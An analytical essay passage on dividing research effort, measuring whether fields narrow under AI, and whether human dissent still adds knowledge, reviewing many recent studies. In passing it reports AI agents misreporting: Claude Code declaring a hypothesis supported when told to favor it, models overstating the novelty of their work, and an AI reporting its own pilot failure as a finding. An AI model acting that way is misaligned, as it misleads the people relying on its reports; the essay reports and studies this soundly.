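Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations with other numbers and found that the benefit of poor communication mostly disappeared. Zollman had made the problem very hard, with success rates of 50% for the old treatment and 50.1% for the new. In groups of ten, with a thousand trials per scientist in each round, poor communication stopped helping at all once the new treatment worked 52.5% of the time. These results weaken the case for scientists talking to each other less, which some philosophers had come close to recommending.

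Limiting communication also stopped being worth the delay in large groups. With 100 scientists and Zollman's own success rates, fully connected groups found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. Groups in which each scientist had two neighbors found it every time, but needed 1,977 rounds. Waiting about 100 times as long would make sense only if a community cared a great deal about gaining the last 0.88 percentage points.

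Rosenstock and colleagues found that transient diversity was needed in every model they examined. They object to creating it by hiding data from people, which is an odd remedy when good data are scarce. They would rather have scientists see everything but keep testing both options, or require more evidence before dropping a theory. They also discuss a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which agents usually choose the option with the best record but try the other one at some fixed rate. Poor communication helps when that rate is low, but fully connected groups do better when it is high.

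Programmers can set AI agents' rate of exploration directly and let the agents share everything, which would be difficult with human researchers who have careers to protect. The case for restricting communication would be stronger where a few agents face a hard problem with little data.

### Followers and mavericks

Kitcher's and Strevens's models fit a race to a single target, such as the structure of DNA, where a second discovery adds little. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, argue that in most research, groups instead work on related questions and build on one another's results. They represent a research topic as a landscape in which each point is an approach (a combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory) and its height is how significant the results would be. Simulated scientists start on flat ground and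 can't see the hills until they or others have found them.

Weisberg and Muldoon simulated three kinds of scientist. The first kind ignore everyone else and try to keep improving on their current approach. Followers are drawn to approaches that others have already tried, while mavericks avoid them. Groups made up only of followers did worse than groups whose members ignored each other, and groups of mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive, so Weisberg and Muldoon recommended a mixture for many fields.

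These results have not held up well. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) traced the argument for dividing labor to errors in the original study and showed that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy. They also found reason to doubt that learning from others helps much in more complicated landscapes. In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) attributed the suggestion that everyone should be a maverick to implausible modeling choices. But in Thoma's own landscape model, dividing labor between explorers and followers largely brings the expected benefits.

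So the landscape models give a funder no good reason to hire a fixed percentage of mavericks, but they do give a reason to pay attention to how researchers copy one another. In the simulations in Wu's *Better than Best*, agents who switched to a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform agents who always switched to the best one available, because copying the best solution reduces the group's variety. Many AI research systems rank candidate ideas and develop the top one. Drawing at random from all the ideas that beat the current one would be a small change to the code, although a result from a simple simulation may not carry over.

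### When a few owners direct many copies of one model

In all these models, people don't all do the same thing because they compete for credit, start with different opinions, cling to them, or haven't heard the latest results. These reasons apply much less to copies of one AI model working for one company, since the copies start from the same training, can share results immediately, and have no careers to advance.

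AI agents have an owner who can tell them what to work on. Kitcher compared his communities with an imaginary philosopher-monarch who had complete control over the scientific workforce, and a company with a million AI agents is closer to that position than anyone has been. In some ways this should help long shots. The company gets the credit whichever approach succeeds, so it has a reason to put 28 of its 100 units on B, whereas 100 ambitious scientists would all have stayed on A. It can also move a thousand agents to a neglected approach in an afternoon, which deals with the problem of critical mass.

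But Kitcher's monarch also wants only knowledge and can judge the merits of theories without error, which owners cannot do. Among a thousand scientists estimating B's chances, some will be far too optimistic, and they are the ones who work on it. If every agent relies on a single model's estimate, they all share its mistakes.

When the budget is large, underrating an approach does less harm than leaving it out. Suppose the model estimates B's chances at 0.001 when they are really 0.1. A's head start grows from 44 units to 138. With a budget of 100 units, B now gets nothing, but with 1,000 it still gets 431, which is more than enough to test it properly. So an owner with plenty of labor can badly underrate an approach and still give it a proper test, provided the owner follows the rule. But if the model gives B a zero chance or leaves it off the list, B gets nothing however large the budget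 is. Owners with a lot of computing power may therefore learn more by asking outsiders what is missing from the list than by arguing about the probabilities on it.

Owners may also want something other than knowledge. A company might prefer A because it can patent the result, or stop funding B because another problem pays better. Several companies would help if they judged B differently, but less if they trained similar models on similar data. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that even among human scientists, a good distribution of effort depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand. With AI, institutions have to do nearly all of the distributing, because most of the individual motives are gone.

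To restore something like those motives, Singer and Garzino Demo propose teams of models with different and partly conflicting goals, and rewards for models that pursue different hypotheses from the rest. They don't think it is enough to tell a model to play devil's advocate, since its criticism will usually have the same gaps as its training data. Models with different training data or architectures would be more likely to make different mistakes, and so might supply the fresh attempts that the calculation assumes.

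Stubbornness is easier to replace, because an owner can decide in advance to keep the agents on B until a set amount of work has failed, whatever the rest of the system concludes. In Zollman's example, such a rule would have kept the optimistic researcher going for another round. The rule includes a stopping point, so the variety it protects is also transient.

However, the person who makes such a rule can usually cancel it. The chemist Joseph Priestley went on defending phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly give off, after nearly all other chemists had abandoned it. Kitcher thinks this was good for chemistry even if it was unreasonable of Priestley. Nobody could have reassigned Priestley, but an owner can reassign an AI agent whenever the budget gets tight. A funder who pays for work on B might therefore put the number of units in the contract.

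## Measuring whether a field is narrowing

A funder who pays for work on an unpopular approach also needs to know what the rest of the field is doing. If the field is already varied, the money may do more good elsewhere. If it is narrowing, one protected project won't be enough. General impressions are a poor guide, because a field can publish more papers every year while its research becomes less varied.

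### What to measure

An embedding model turns a text into a list of hundreds of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Papers with similar content have points close together, so the spread of a field's points is a rough measure of the range of topics it covers.

Researchers define spread in several ways. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues take 1,000 papers at random, find their average position, and measure the distance from that point to the farthest paper. A single distant paper can change that figure a lot. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), Tang and Yang instead average the distance between all pairs of texts. A compromise is the distance that 90% of pairs fall below, which reflects distant papers without depending on a single outlier. *Embedding or bridging?*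 (2026) applies this measure to the references in a single article, but it would work for a field too.

The choice between average and maximum distance can decide the result. Suppose a field has 80 papers on a popular approach and 20 on a minority one, and set the distance between two papers to 0 if they share an approach and 1 if they don't. The average distance between pairs is 0.32. If AI then adds 900 papers on the popular approach, the average falls to 0.04, although all 20 minority papers are still there and the maximum is still 1. The average depends on the minority approach's share of the field, and the maximum only on whether anyone is working on that approach. A funder should look at both and also count the minority papers.

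The center of the field can also move. This drift shows where attention is going, but it doesn't mean the field is narrowing. A whole field may adopt a new instrument and stay as varied as before.

Hao and colleagues also measure whether researchers respond to one another. They take all the papers that cite the same earlier work and define "follow-on engagement" as the percentage of pairs in which one paper cites the other. A group of n papers forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten papers form 45 pairs, and nine citations among them would give 20%. A low percentage suggests that people are building on the same famous result without reading each other's work. Many citations are courtesies, so a high percentage is only weak evidence of healthy criticism.

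The last measure is the share of papers that report a null result, meaning the researchers found no effect or no difference. Null results are one of the main ways researchers in a field learn that something they believed is false.

### Papers that use AI cover less ground

Hao and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. To find the ones that used AI, they trained BERT, an early language model, on papers from AI journals and conferences, then used it to classify titles and abstracts. Its F1 score was 0.875 when checked against human experts, where 1 means no missed papers and no false alarms. It flagged 310,957 papers as using AI, or 0.75% of the total.

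AI seems to have greatly helped the scientists who used it. They published 3.02 times more papers a year, received 4.84 times more citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. But AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. Follow-on engagement was 22% lower among papers that cited AI work, a pattern Hao and colleagues call "lonely crowds".

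The papers that cited a typical AI paper were spread 3.46% more widely than those that cited other work, so AI papers do not seem to narrow the research that builds on them. The narrowing comes from the topics AI papers address in the first place. Hao and colleagues found that the use of AI in a topic depended on how much data was available, and hardly at all on funding or earlier impact. This fits Messeri and Crockett's prediction that researchers will drift toward whatever the tools make easy.

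It is harder to say what AI caused. Hao and colleagues write in their abstract that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics. That claim is stronger than their design supports, and they acknowledge later that they can't fully establish causation. Scientists who take up AI may be better funded or more ambitious than those who don't. Hao and colleagues also compared people with similar early careers, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

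The smaller spread of topics among AI papers is weak evidence that AI narrows whole fields. Papers that use electron microscopes are probably also less spread out than papers in general, because any tool suits some questions better than others. AI papers also share a vocabulary, which may place them closer together in the embedding space even when their subjects differ. And they make up less than 1% of papers, too few to have narrowed the six sciences by much. Better evidence would be a whole field narrowing as its use of AI rose, starting with the subfields that adopted AI first.

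Most of the AI in these data is also older than language models. The most common methods include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which find patterns in large datasets, so it is not surprising that they flourished where data were plentiful. A language model can work from a few papers and an argument, and might not have the same bias toward data-rich topics. Hao and colleagues see similar patterns in papers since 2023 but call that analysis preliminary. As Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* points out, the method aims to detect explicit uses of AI tools, such as data analysis, so it would miss a biologist who asked a chatbot what to study next.

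### Trends in whole fields

Computer science has narrowed. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) took the ten most distinctive keywords from each of 7.2 million abstracts. They measured how unequally the keywords were used each year with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and close to 1 if one keyword has nearly all the uses. The coefficient was flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 after 2017, the year researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Of 918,862 moves by researchers from one subfield to another, 54% ended in AI.

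Lu and colleagues also tracked ideas, treating a noun as an idea if it appeared in at least ten papers two years in a row. New ideas surged after each breakthrough in AI and then became rarer, and the number in use later fell below its ceiling. The fall was modest after the image-recognition model AlexNet in 2012 and severe after the Transformer. Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, though, because old ideas often get new names.

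The narrowing began five years before ChatGPT, when computer scientists were crowding into AI as a subject but AI was not yet doing their research for them. It is therefore better evidence of how a very successful research program affects neighboring ones than of the effects of AI-led science, although AI-led science might well produce more such programs.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the words and technical terms in the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The variety of vocabulary barely changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell at a nearly constant rate from 2015, then slightly more slowly after 2021.

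Journals standardizing their articles caused much of the sharp drop in variety that seemed to occur in the health and life sciences after 2022, just when language models arrived. More papers contained the same passages on licensing, open data and author contributions. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases, the trend came much closer to flat, so a funder who relied on the raw figures would have raised a false alarm.

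Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about medicine. They placed 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 in an embedding space and measured how far each year's papers were, on average, from that year's center. After ChatGPT appeared, the center moved faster, especially in medicine, where the average distance grew at first and then shrank. The two studies represent papers differently, and it is not clear which is right about medicine. Because the contraction is small, recent and dependent on the method, it justifies continued monitoring but not yet reorganizing a budget.

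All of these data stop in 2025. Acknowledged AI use in mathematics preprints rose sharply in 2026, so a flat trend through 2025 offers little reassurance about later years.

### What models propose, and what they leave out

Another approach is to examine the ideas AI systems suggest when asked. Bao and colleagues took 121,640 recent preprints, extracted the puzzle each one addressed, removed the original hypotheses, and had 26 models propose new ones. They then invited each preprint's authors to rate five of the proposals for novelty, feasibility, and probability of being true, and to say how willing they would be to adopt them. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

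In Bao and colleagues' study, models that answer directly produced very similar hypotheses. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, covered a wider range and differed more from one another, but the results did not robustly show whether they were more or less varied than people. The leading models are now reasoning models, so similarity is probably less of a worry than it was. Bao and colleagues also found no evidence that models from the same company were especially alike, so using models from several companies may add less variety than it seems to.

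Tang and Yang tested four research agents that can search the literature and refine their own proposals, and a baseline that proposes an idea in a single step. Running on five language models, these systems generated 219,655 ideas from sets of five recent papers. They were told to produce novel ideas, in one case ideas "unlike anything seen before". Within a research area, the ideas were still 7.5% less spread out than the human papers. Mathematics was the only exception among the twelve fields. About 90% of the ideas included a method that was not in the starting papers, but only 10.5% addressed a new question.

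The comparison itself probably accounts for some of the gap, since an idea that blends five papers will tend to fall between them. Four of the five models were also small, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, was much stronger and produced the least varied ideas. Ideas from different models were farther apart than ideas in general, which suggests that mixing models could close roughly a third of the gap with human papers.

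Null hypotheses are the clearest omission in Bao and colleagues' results. People don't often propose that two things are unrelated, but every model did so even less often, including one that could search the web. This is probably because journals publish few null results, so models have few to learn from. It is worrying that models rarely propose unprompted that an accepted effect does not exist, since this is about the simplest form of dissent.

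Published papers may be moving the same way. Among the 39 million, the share of abstracts without any null claim had been falling, perhaps because of reforms such as registering studies in advance, but it rose in both medicine and social science after ChatGPT's release. Bao and colleagues attribute this rise to language models, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Their detector also relies on wording, which has changed. Bekkerman and colleagues found 796 common words whose use surged after 2022 and 199 whose use declined. The detector may therefore miss some null results that the abstracts still report.

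Having another model pick out the most original ideas may not correct this. When Bao and colleagues gave three models the same rating instructions as the scientists, no model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any question. Most scores clustered a little above the middle of the scale. Existing automated measures of novelty did little better than chance at choosing the more novel of two hypotheses. A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did better, choosing the more novel of two biology hypotheses 69% of the time. But scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more probable and more feasible, so a model trained to predict those ratings may favor familiar ideas.

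The three judges are models from 2025, and newer ones may agree more with experts. A laboratory can check this with little effort by having its own scientists rate a hundred ideas and comparing their ratings with a model's before it lets the model discard any.

### Agents that chose varied methods

The best evidence against the monoculture worry comes from experiments that give many analysts the same data and question. In one well-known experiment, 73 teams of social scientists tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) ran the same task 20 times with each of two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

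The agents used a variety of analyses instead of settling on one. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex 359, compared with 342 from 20 of the human teams. The estimates were broadly similar across the three groups, and most were consistent with an effect of zero. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the variety of human methods and that Claude Code exceeded it.

Whether Codex analyses vary as much as human ones depends on the measure. Jaccard similarity is the number of choices that two analyses share, divided by the number that appear in either. Codex was a good deal more uniform than people on this measure, with a typical pair of analyses scoring 0.70, compared with about 0.45 for pairs of human analyses and for pairs from Claude Code. Both agents also varied less than people in which countries they included, a choice that had caused much of the disagreement among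 the human teams. A quarter of the sampled human teams included Eastern Europe, but only two of the 20 Claude Code runs and one of the 20 Codex runs did.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in a stock-market fund. The agents disagreed much as human teams do, but over a narrower range. All 150 fitted a trend line, and none used the approach based on relative changes that 58% of human teams had chosen in a similar study. The instructions may have led them toward trend lines. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents built on four models chose their own methods. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), their results varied about as much as those in human studies, and changing the model or its assigned persona shifted the results.

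Agents can use varied methods when nobody shows them a preferred answer, though they may all miss the same option. Varied methods also don't guarantee an honest conclusion. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select results that favored the hypothesis, its estimates hardly changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Someone tracking only the methods and estimates would have noticed little of this change.

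### When narrowing is harmless

A field should narrow once it has found the right answer. By the late 1990s, controlled trials had tested the rival explanations for ulcers, so there was little reason to keep testing whether stress was the main cause, and patients lost nothing when researchers stopped. But an embedding of ulcer papers from the early 1950s, when nearly all of them concerned acid, would have looked narrow too, even though the main evidence against bacteria in that decade was Palmer's flawed study.

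Gao and Xiao's experiment contains both kinds of convergence. One hypothesis concerned the quoted spread, the gap between the prices at which traders offer to buy and to sell. This measure leaves little room for interpretation. The Claude agents and the OpenAI agents never saw each other's work, yet both groups' median estimate was a fall of 6.2% a year. This agreement is reassuring because each group could have reached a different estimate.

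Written reviews from other AI agents left the spread of the Claude agents' estimates almost unchanged. Gao and Xiao then showed the agents the five top-rated reports, and the spread shrank by 80–99% among agents that moved to the same kind of measure. But for trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. They were copying and had no analytical reason to switch. An outsider who saw only the final estimates could easily mistake this agreement for a settled question.

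The concentration that Hao and colleagues describe doesn't look harmless, because researchers moved toward topics with plenty of data when nobody had shown that the neglected topics were unpromising. Hao and colleagues accept that it has some benefits, since overlapping work makes replication easier. Researchers are also concentrating on the same questions, and people who study the same question can still disagree about the answer.

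In *The Variance Paradox*, Ghafouri (2025) argues that narrowing may come before a burst of new ideas. If AI makes different fields express their findings in similar ways, variety would fall at first, but people could combine those findings more easily. Variety would then recover, provided that people select and rework what AI produces. This is possible, but Ghafouri offers a theory without data from any field, and a temporary decline looks the same at first as a lasting one. Anyone who relies on the argument should therefore say in advance when they expect variety to recover.

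Convergence can harm a field even when it is correct. Lu and colleagues point out that neural networks, which now dominate AI, spent decades as a minority research program, and that a field that abandons all other approaches may lose what it needs for its next breakthrough. This seems a good reason to preserve data, instruments and a few specialists, but it does not justify keeping half the field on an approach that has already failed a fair test.

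### A monitoring protocol

A funder, a journal or a large laboratory could monitor its field once a year as follows.

1. Choose the field's boundaries and collect at least ten years of titles and abstracts. Remove stock phrases, use one embedding model for every year, and repeat the analysis with a second.
2. Draw random samples of the same size from each year. Record the average distance between pairs, the distance that 90% of pairs fall below, and the movement of the center.
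3. List the known minority programs by name and count their papers, as a total and as a share of the field. Ask outsiders what is missing from the list.
4. Measure follow-on engagement at a fixed age, such as three years after the original paper, because recent papers have had less time to collect citations.
5. Have people read a few hundred abstracts from each year for null results, to check whatever software does the counting. Where studies are registered in advance, find out how many never reported a result.
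6. Give one open question to several AI models and a few human teams that can't see each other's work. Note any method that people use and no model tries. Gao and Xiao's whole experiment cost $1,558, so the human teams will be the main expense.
7. Decide beforehand what will trigger a closer look, for instance two successive yearly falls that are each larger than any in the baseline period. Then ask which test ruled out the approaches that are disappearing. If nobody can name one, pay for one.

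## Judging whether human dissent still adds knowledge

Comparing AI models with human teams costs money, nearly all of it spent on the humans. If the models are also more accurate than any person in the field, it is hard to see why anyone should consult people who disagree with the models, let alone fund their research.

Human dissenters are sometimes right, but that alone doesn't show that their dissent adds knowledge. Suppose an AI system answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an expert 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the AI is right 89% of the time, so anyone who had to choose between them should choose the AI. But a laboratory can often combine their judgments, and a less accurate judge can improve the combined result by making different mistakes from the AI's.

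### What a less accurate judge can add

Suppose n AI judges estimate the same quantity, such as how much a drug lowers blood pressure. Each estimate is the truth plus an error. Over many questions, the errors average zero and have variance (average squared size) s². Errors are correlated when judges tend to be wrong in the same cases. The correlation r between two judges' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

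The error variance of the judges' average is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², so it equals

[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding judges shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. With 1,000 AI judges and r = 0.6, the variance is about 0.60s², roughly the same as with 1.7 independent judges. Adding more AI judges could not bring it below 0.6s².

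Now add ten people, each with an error variance of 4s², so that each is much less accurate than any of the AI judges. Their errors have a correlation of 0.1 with one another and none with the AI's. By the same formula, the variance of their average is 4s²(0.1 + 0.9/10) = 0.76s². The best combination weights each group's average by the inverse of its variance, which puts 56% on the AI average and 44% on the human one. Its variance is

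s² / (1/0.60 + 1/0.76) ≈ 0.34s².

The ten people removed nearly half of the error variance that 1,000 AI judges left. Even one person would have cut that variance to 0.52s².

The laboratory has to weight the groups sensibly, though. If it averaged all 1,010 judgments equally, people would have only 1% of the weight and the variance would be 0.59s². Giving each group half the weight is close to optimal here. But if the AI judges' error variance fell tenfold and nothing else changed, the best combination would reduce the remaining variance by only 7%, and an equal split would more than triple it. So this argument for human dissent gets weaker as AI gets more accurate, unless people get more accurate too.

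### When people consult the same AI

The example assumes that human and AI errors are unrelated, which becomes less realistic as researchers learn a field from AI summaries and ask chatbots to interpret results. If the correlation between the two groups' average errors rises to 0.5, the best combination has a variance of 0.50s². At a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 0.59s², and above about 0.89 the human average no longer helps.

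Each person may still have a good reason to copy the AI average. Someone who repeats it instead of giving their own estimate cuts their error variance from 4s² to 0.60s². But if all ten do this, the error variance of the combined estimate rises from 0.34s² back to 0.60s². A funder who rewards reviewers for individual accuracy would be encouraging this copying.

Recording people's judgments before they see the AI's answer is an easy precaution, but it won't help much if they learned the subject from the same AI. A field may therefore also need some researchers who form their views without that AI.

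### A test with 73 theorists and 25 models

In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 13 senior social scientists, 60 doctoral students and 25 AI models to predict which features of an academic paper, such as its discipline or its authors' estimated demographics, are associated with whether it discusses racial or gender inequality. Each participant chose five of 13 features, then three of the 78 possible pairs of features, and said whether each made such a discussion more or less likely. Li and colleagues scored the choices against patterns that a statistical analysis had found in tens of thousands of papers. A perfect answer scores 1 and random guessing averages 0.

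| Task | Average person | Average model | 73 people combined | 25 models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Race, pairs | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Gender, pairs | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

The average model matched or beat the average person on three tasks, and neither did better than chance on the fourth. The human crowd was clearly better only on single features for race. Its lead on single features for gender could easily be due to chance, as could the models' lead on pairs for race.

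The human crowd scored higher entirely because its members' answers varied more. Under this scoring rule, the earlier formula can be rewritten so that a crowd's score equals its members' average score divided by the square root of S + (1 − S)/n, where S is the average similarity between two members' answers. On single features for race, S was 0.76 for the models and 0.49 for the people, so the models scored 0.475 as a crowd and the people 0.584, even though their average individual scores were nearly equal. A thousand models with the same similarity would have scored 0.478.

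However, Li and colleagues did not test a mixed crowd or report how far the two groups' errors overlap, which is the most important number for deciding whether to add people to an AI panel. Some results suggest the overlap was large. Only 18 of the 98 participants chose the share of female authors as a predictor of whether a paper discusses race, although it was among the strongest predictors. In the gender task, everyone who chose one particular pair of features got the direction wrong. Ten people who share the AI's misconceptions would add much less than the ten in the worked example.

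Li and colleagues then showed both the people and the models the true patterns and let them revise the theories they had written to explain their predictions. The models changed the content of their theories 42% more than people did. But people changed their theories more when their predictions had been worse, while the models changed theirs about as much whether their predictions had been right or wrong. That makes it hard to call the models' larger revisions open-minded, and Li and colleagues suggest that the models may simply have written a new theory for a new prompt.

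Raters who did not know who wrote each theory preferred the AI theories to the human ones. The AI theories were longer and had more causal steps. Raters tended to reward this complexity, though it had no clear connection with accurate predictions. A funder who chose between a dissenting human theory and an AI theory by reading them would probably favor the AI theory, even on the task where the human crowd knew more.

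This was a single study of an unusual topic, and its results may not last. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models and found that 44% had largely disappeared.

### Where a score settles the question

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report a much less encouraging result for human researchers. Teams of five AI agents looked for ways to train small language models out of bad habits such as deception and flattery. For up to 48 hours, the agents repeatedly proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and checked its scores on several benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with AI safety experience to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. On all seven problems the researchers addressed, the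 agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

The researchers got one attempt each, without seeing any results, whereas the AI figure is the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison. They also started 30 AI runs from the human ideas and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. This suggests that one more person's idea added little, but it doesn't show that human ideas are worthless, since all the agents had read the same literature, most of it by people.

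A computer could score each attempt at these problems within an hour. When a bad idea fails that quickly, a blind spot shared by all the agents matters less, because the score exposes their mistakes and they can try something else. The result is good evidence against funding human dissent where checking is fast and the score measures what people care about, but weak evidence against funding it in fields where a mistaken theory can look right for decades.

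AI may not find something new even when its results can be scored clearly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two models each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The better model achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, apparently by reusing earlier methods, and both models overstated the novelty of their work. Newer models that had probably seen the paper also fell short, so part of the difficulty was in carrying out an idea. *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that 900 AI agents working in 35 laboratories did rigorous research, but that it was less novel than people's.

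Epoch AI has also tested AI models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts, and preferred their own output to better human work. That preference matters a great deal if AI decides which human objections deserve attention. It may not go away by itself, because Queen and Zou found that AI judges' preference for their own output was one of only three effects that had grown stronger.

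### Whether diversity beats ability

People who defend varied teams often cite a stronger claim, that a diverse group can beat a group of the most able people. The claim comes from a model that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. The model has 2,000 points on a ring, each with a random value up to 100. An agent has three step lengths, each between 1 and 12. It tries them in turn, moves whenever a step leads to a higher value, and stops when none does. In a group, each agent starts where the last one got stuck.

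Hong and Page ranked all the possible agents by how well they did alone. A team of the ten best reached an average value of about 92.6, and a team of ten random agents about 94.5. The best agents had similar step lengths and got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized in 2014. Thompson pointed out that the theorem assumes some agent can improve on any answer short of the best one. A large enough random group is then bound to include all the agents it needs, while the "best" group consists of copies of a single agent. Thompson also thought that the simulation showed the value of randomness, which many computer algorithms exploit, and had little to do with diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer disagreed in 2019, arguing that random selection helps in this model because it produces a group with different methods.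 That same year, Patrick Grim, Singer and others made the ring less random, so that skill on one problem carried over to the next, and found that teams of the best agents could then outperform random teams.

Singer seems right about the simulation and Thompson about the theorem. A group of identical experts is an odd comparison for a human committee, but it describes a thousand copies of one AI model quite well.

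The model still gives only limited support to human dissenters. It assumes that agents recognize a better answer whenever they reach one, so a weak agent can never do harm, but in most sciences recognizing the better answer is the hard part. It also limits each agent to three of the twelve possible steps. An agent that could use all twelve would stop only where none of them helped, and no number of three-step agents could then improve on its answer. So Hong and Page's argument gives a reason to add human researchers if they have even one useful step that AI lacks, but not if AI can already do everything they do when they look for an answer.

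### Unrecorded facts, different aims and insurance

One way people may still add knowledge is by knowing something that nobody has written down. A model that had read every paper published by early 1982 could not have learned that technicians in Perth were throwing away Marshall's culture plates after two days. People who have run an experiment many times also know how it goes wrong. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot study, run by an AI, that allowed the models being tested too little text to work with. The models returned no answer in 22% of runs, and the AI reported this as a finding about their abilities. These examples are a reason to ask technicians what they know, but technicians can share that without disagreeing with anyone, and an AI system can then use it.

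People may also want different things from research. A patient who says that a cancer trial should measure quality of life as well as survival is stating a preference, which would be just as relevant if the AI never made a factual mistake. Choosing questions also seems to be harder for AI than answering them. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, the best model chose the same AI safety proposal as experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. A model with better judgment than the researchers would also lose points on a test like this. But when the dispute is about what research is for, people's preferences are part of the answer, and this is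 the one reason for human dissent that should remain valid no matter how much AI improves. It is a stronger reason to give people a say in what to study than to trust their theories.

The last argument for human dissent is that it provides insurance against mistakes. Nobody knows r for questions that nobody can yet check, and it could be close to 1 on the questions where a mistake would be worst. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research could look convincing but contain a critical systematic error, leaving everyone confident in a false conclusion. The paper also says that people, like AI agents, will probably miss many of these errors, so human critics offer only partial protection.

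Human objections could still be worth having even if they were usually wrong. If one in fifty exposes a serious flaw, investigating all fifty makes sense as long as the total cost is less than the harm the flaw would do. Investigations should become cheaper as AI agents take over much of the work.

### Whether varied AI systems could do the same job

This might be an argument for different judges rather than human ones. The correlation of 0.6 in the example applies to a particular set of models, and developers can try to lower it. Suppose a laboratory replaced the ten people with a second set of 1,000 AI judges, as accurate as the first. If the two sets' average errors were uncorrelated, the combined variance would be 0.30s², better than the 0.34s² with people. The second set would do better than the people as long as the correlation between these average errors was below about 0.12.

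AI dissenters also have practical advantages. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an AI agent cost about $4. A developer can also keep a body of research out of a model's training data, which isn't possible with a scientist who has already read it. And AI can produce more unusual ideas when asked. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on one problem and from 42 to 66 on another, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. In separate audits, the more novel method did worse than the usual one on the first problem but much better on the second. The novelty scores also came from an AI judge, and Bao and colleagues found that such judges agree only weakly with experts about novelty.

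So far, though, using different models has not been enough. Li and colleagues used 25 popular models, whose theories still formed a single tight cluster, while most of the human theories lay outside any cluster. Models like these seem far from reaching a correlation as low as 0.12, although systems deliberately built to differ might get much closer. Human dissent is therefore still worth supporting where nobody can check an answer quickly, provided people work independently of the AI. Bao and colleagues' simulations suggest that it is most valuable in saturated fields. Its value will probably shrink if judged on accuracy alone.

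A laboratory can find out how far this has gone in its own field:

1. Collect fifty or more questions whose answers became known only after the models' training data ended.
2. Get answers from the AI panel, and from people who have not seen the panel's answers.
3. Choose the weights for the two groups on half of the questions, and test the combination on the other half.
4. Do the same with a second, differently built AI panel in place of the people.

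If the second AI panel reduces the error as much as the people do, the laboratory can stop paying people to answer that kind of question and instead ask them about questions it can't test.

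## Choosing which unlikely ideas to pursue

A laboratory that asks for unusual ideas will soon have more than it can test, and most will probably be wrong. Starting with the ideas most likely to be true can be a serious mistake, even though it is the obvious way to choose.

### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

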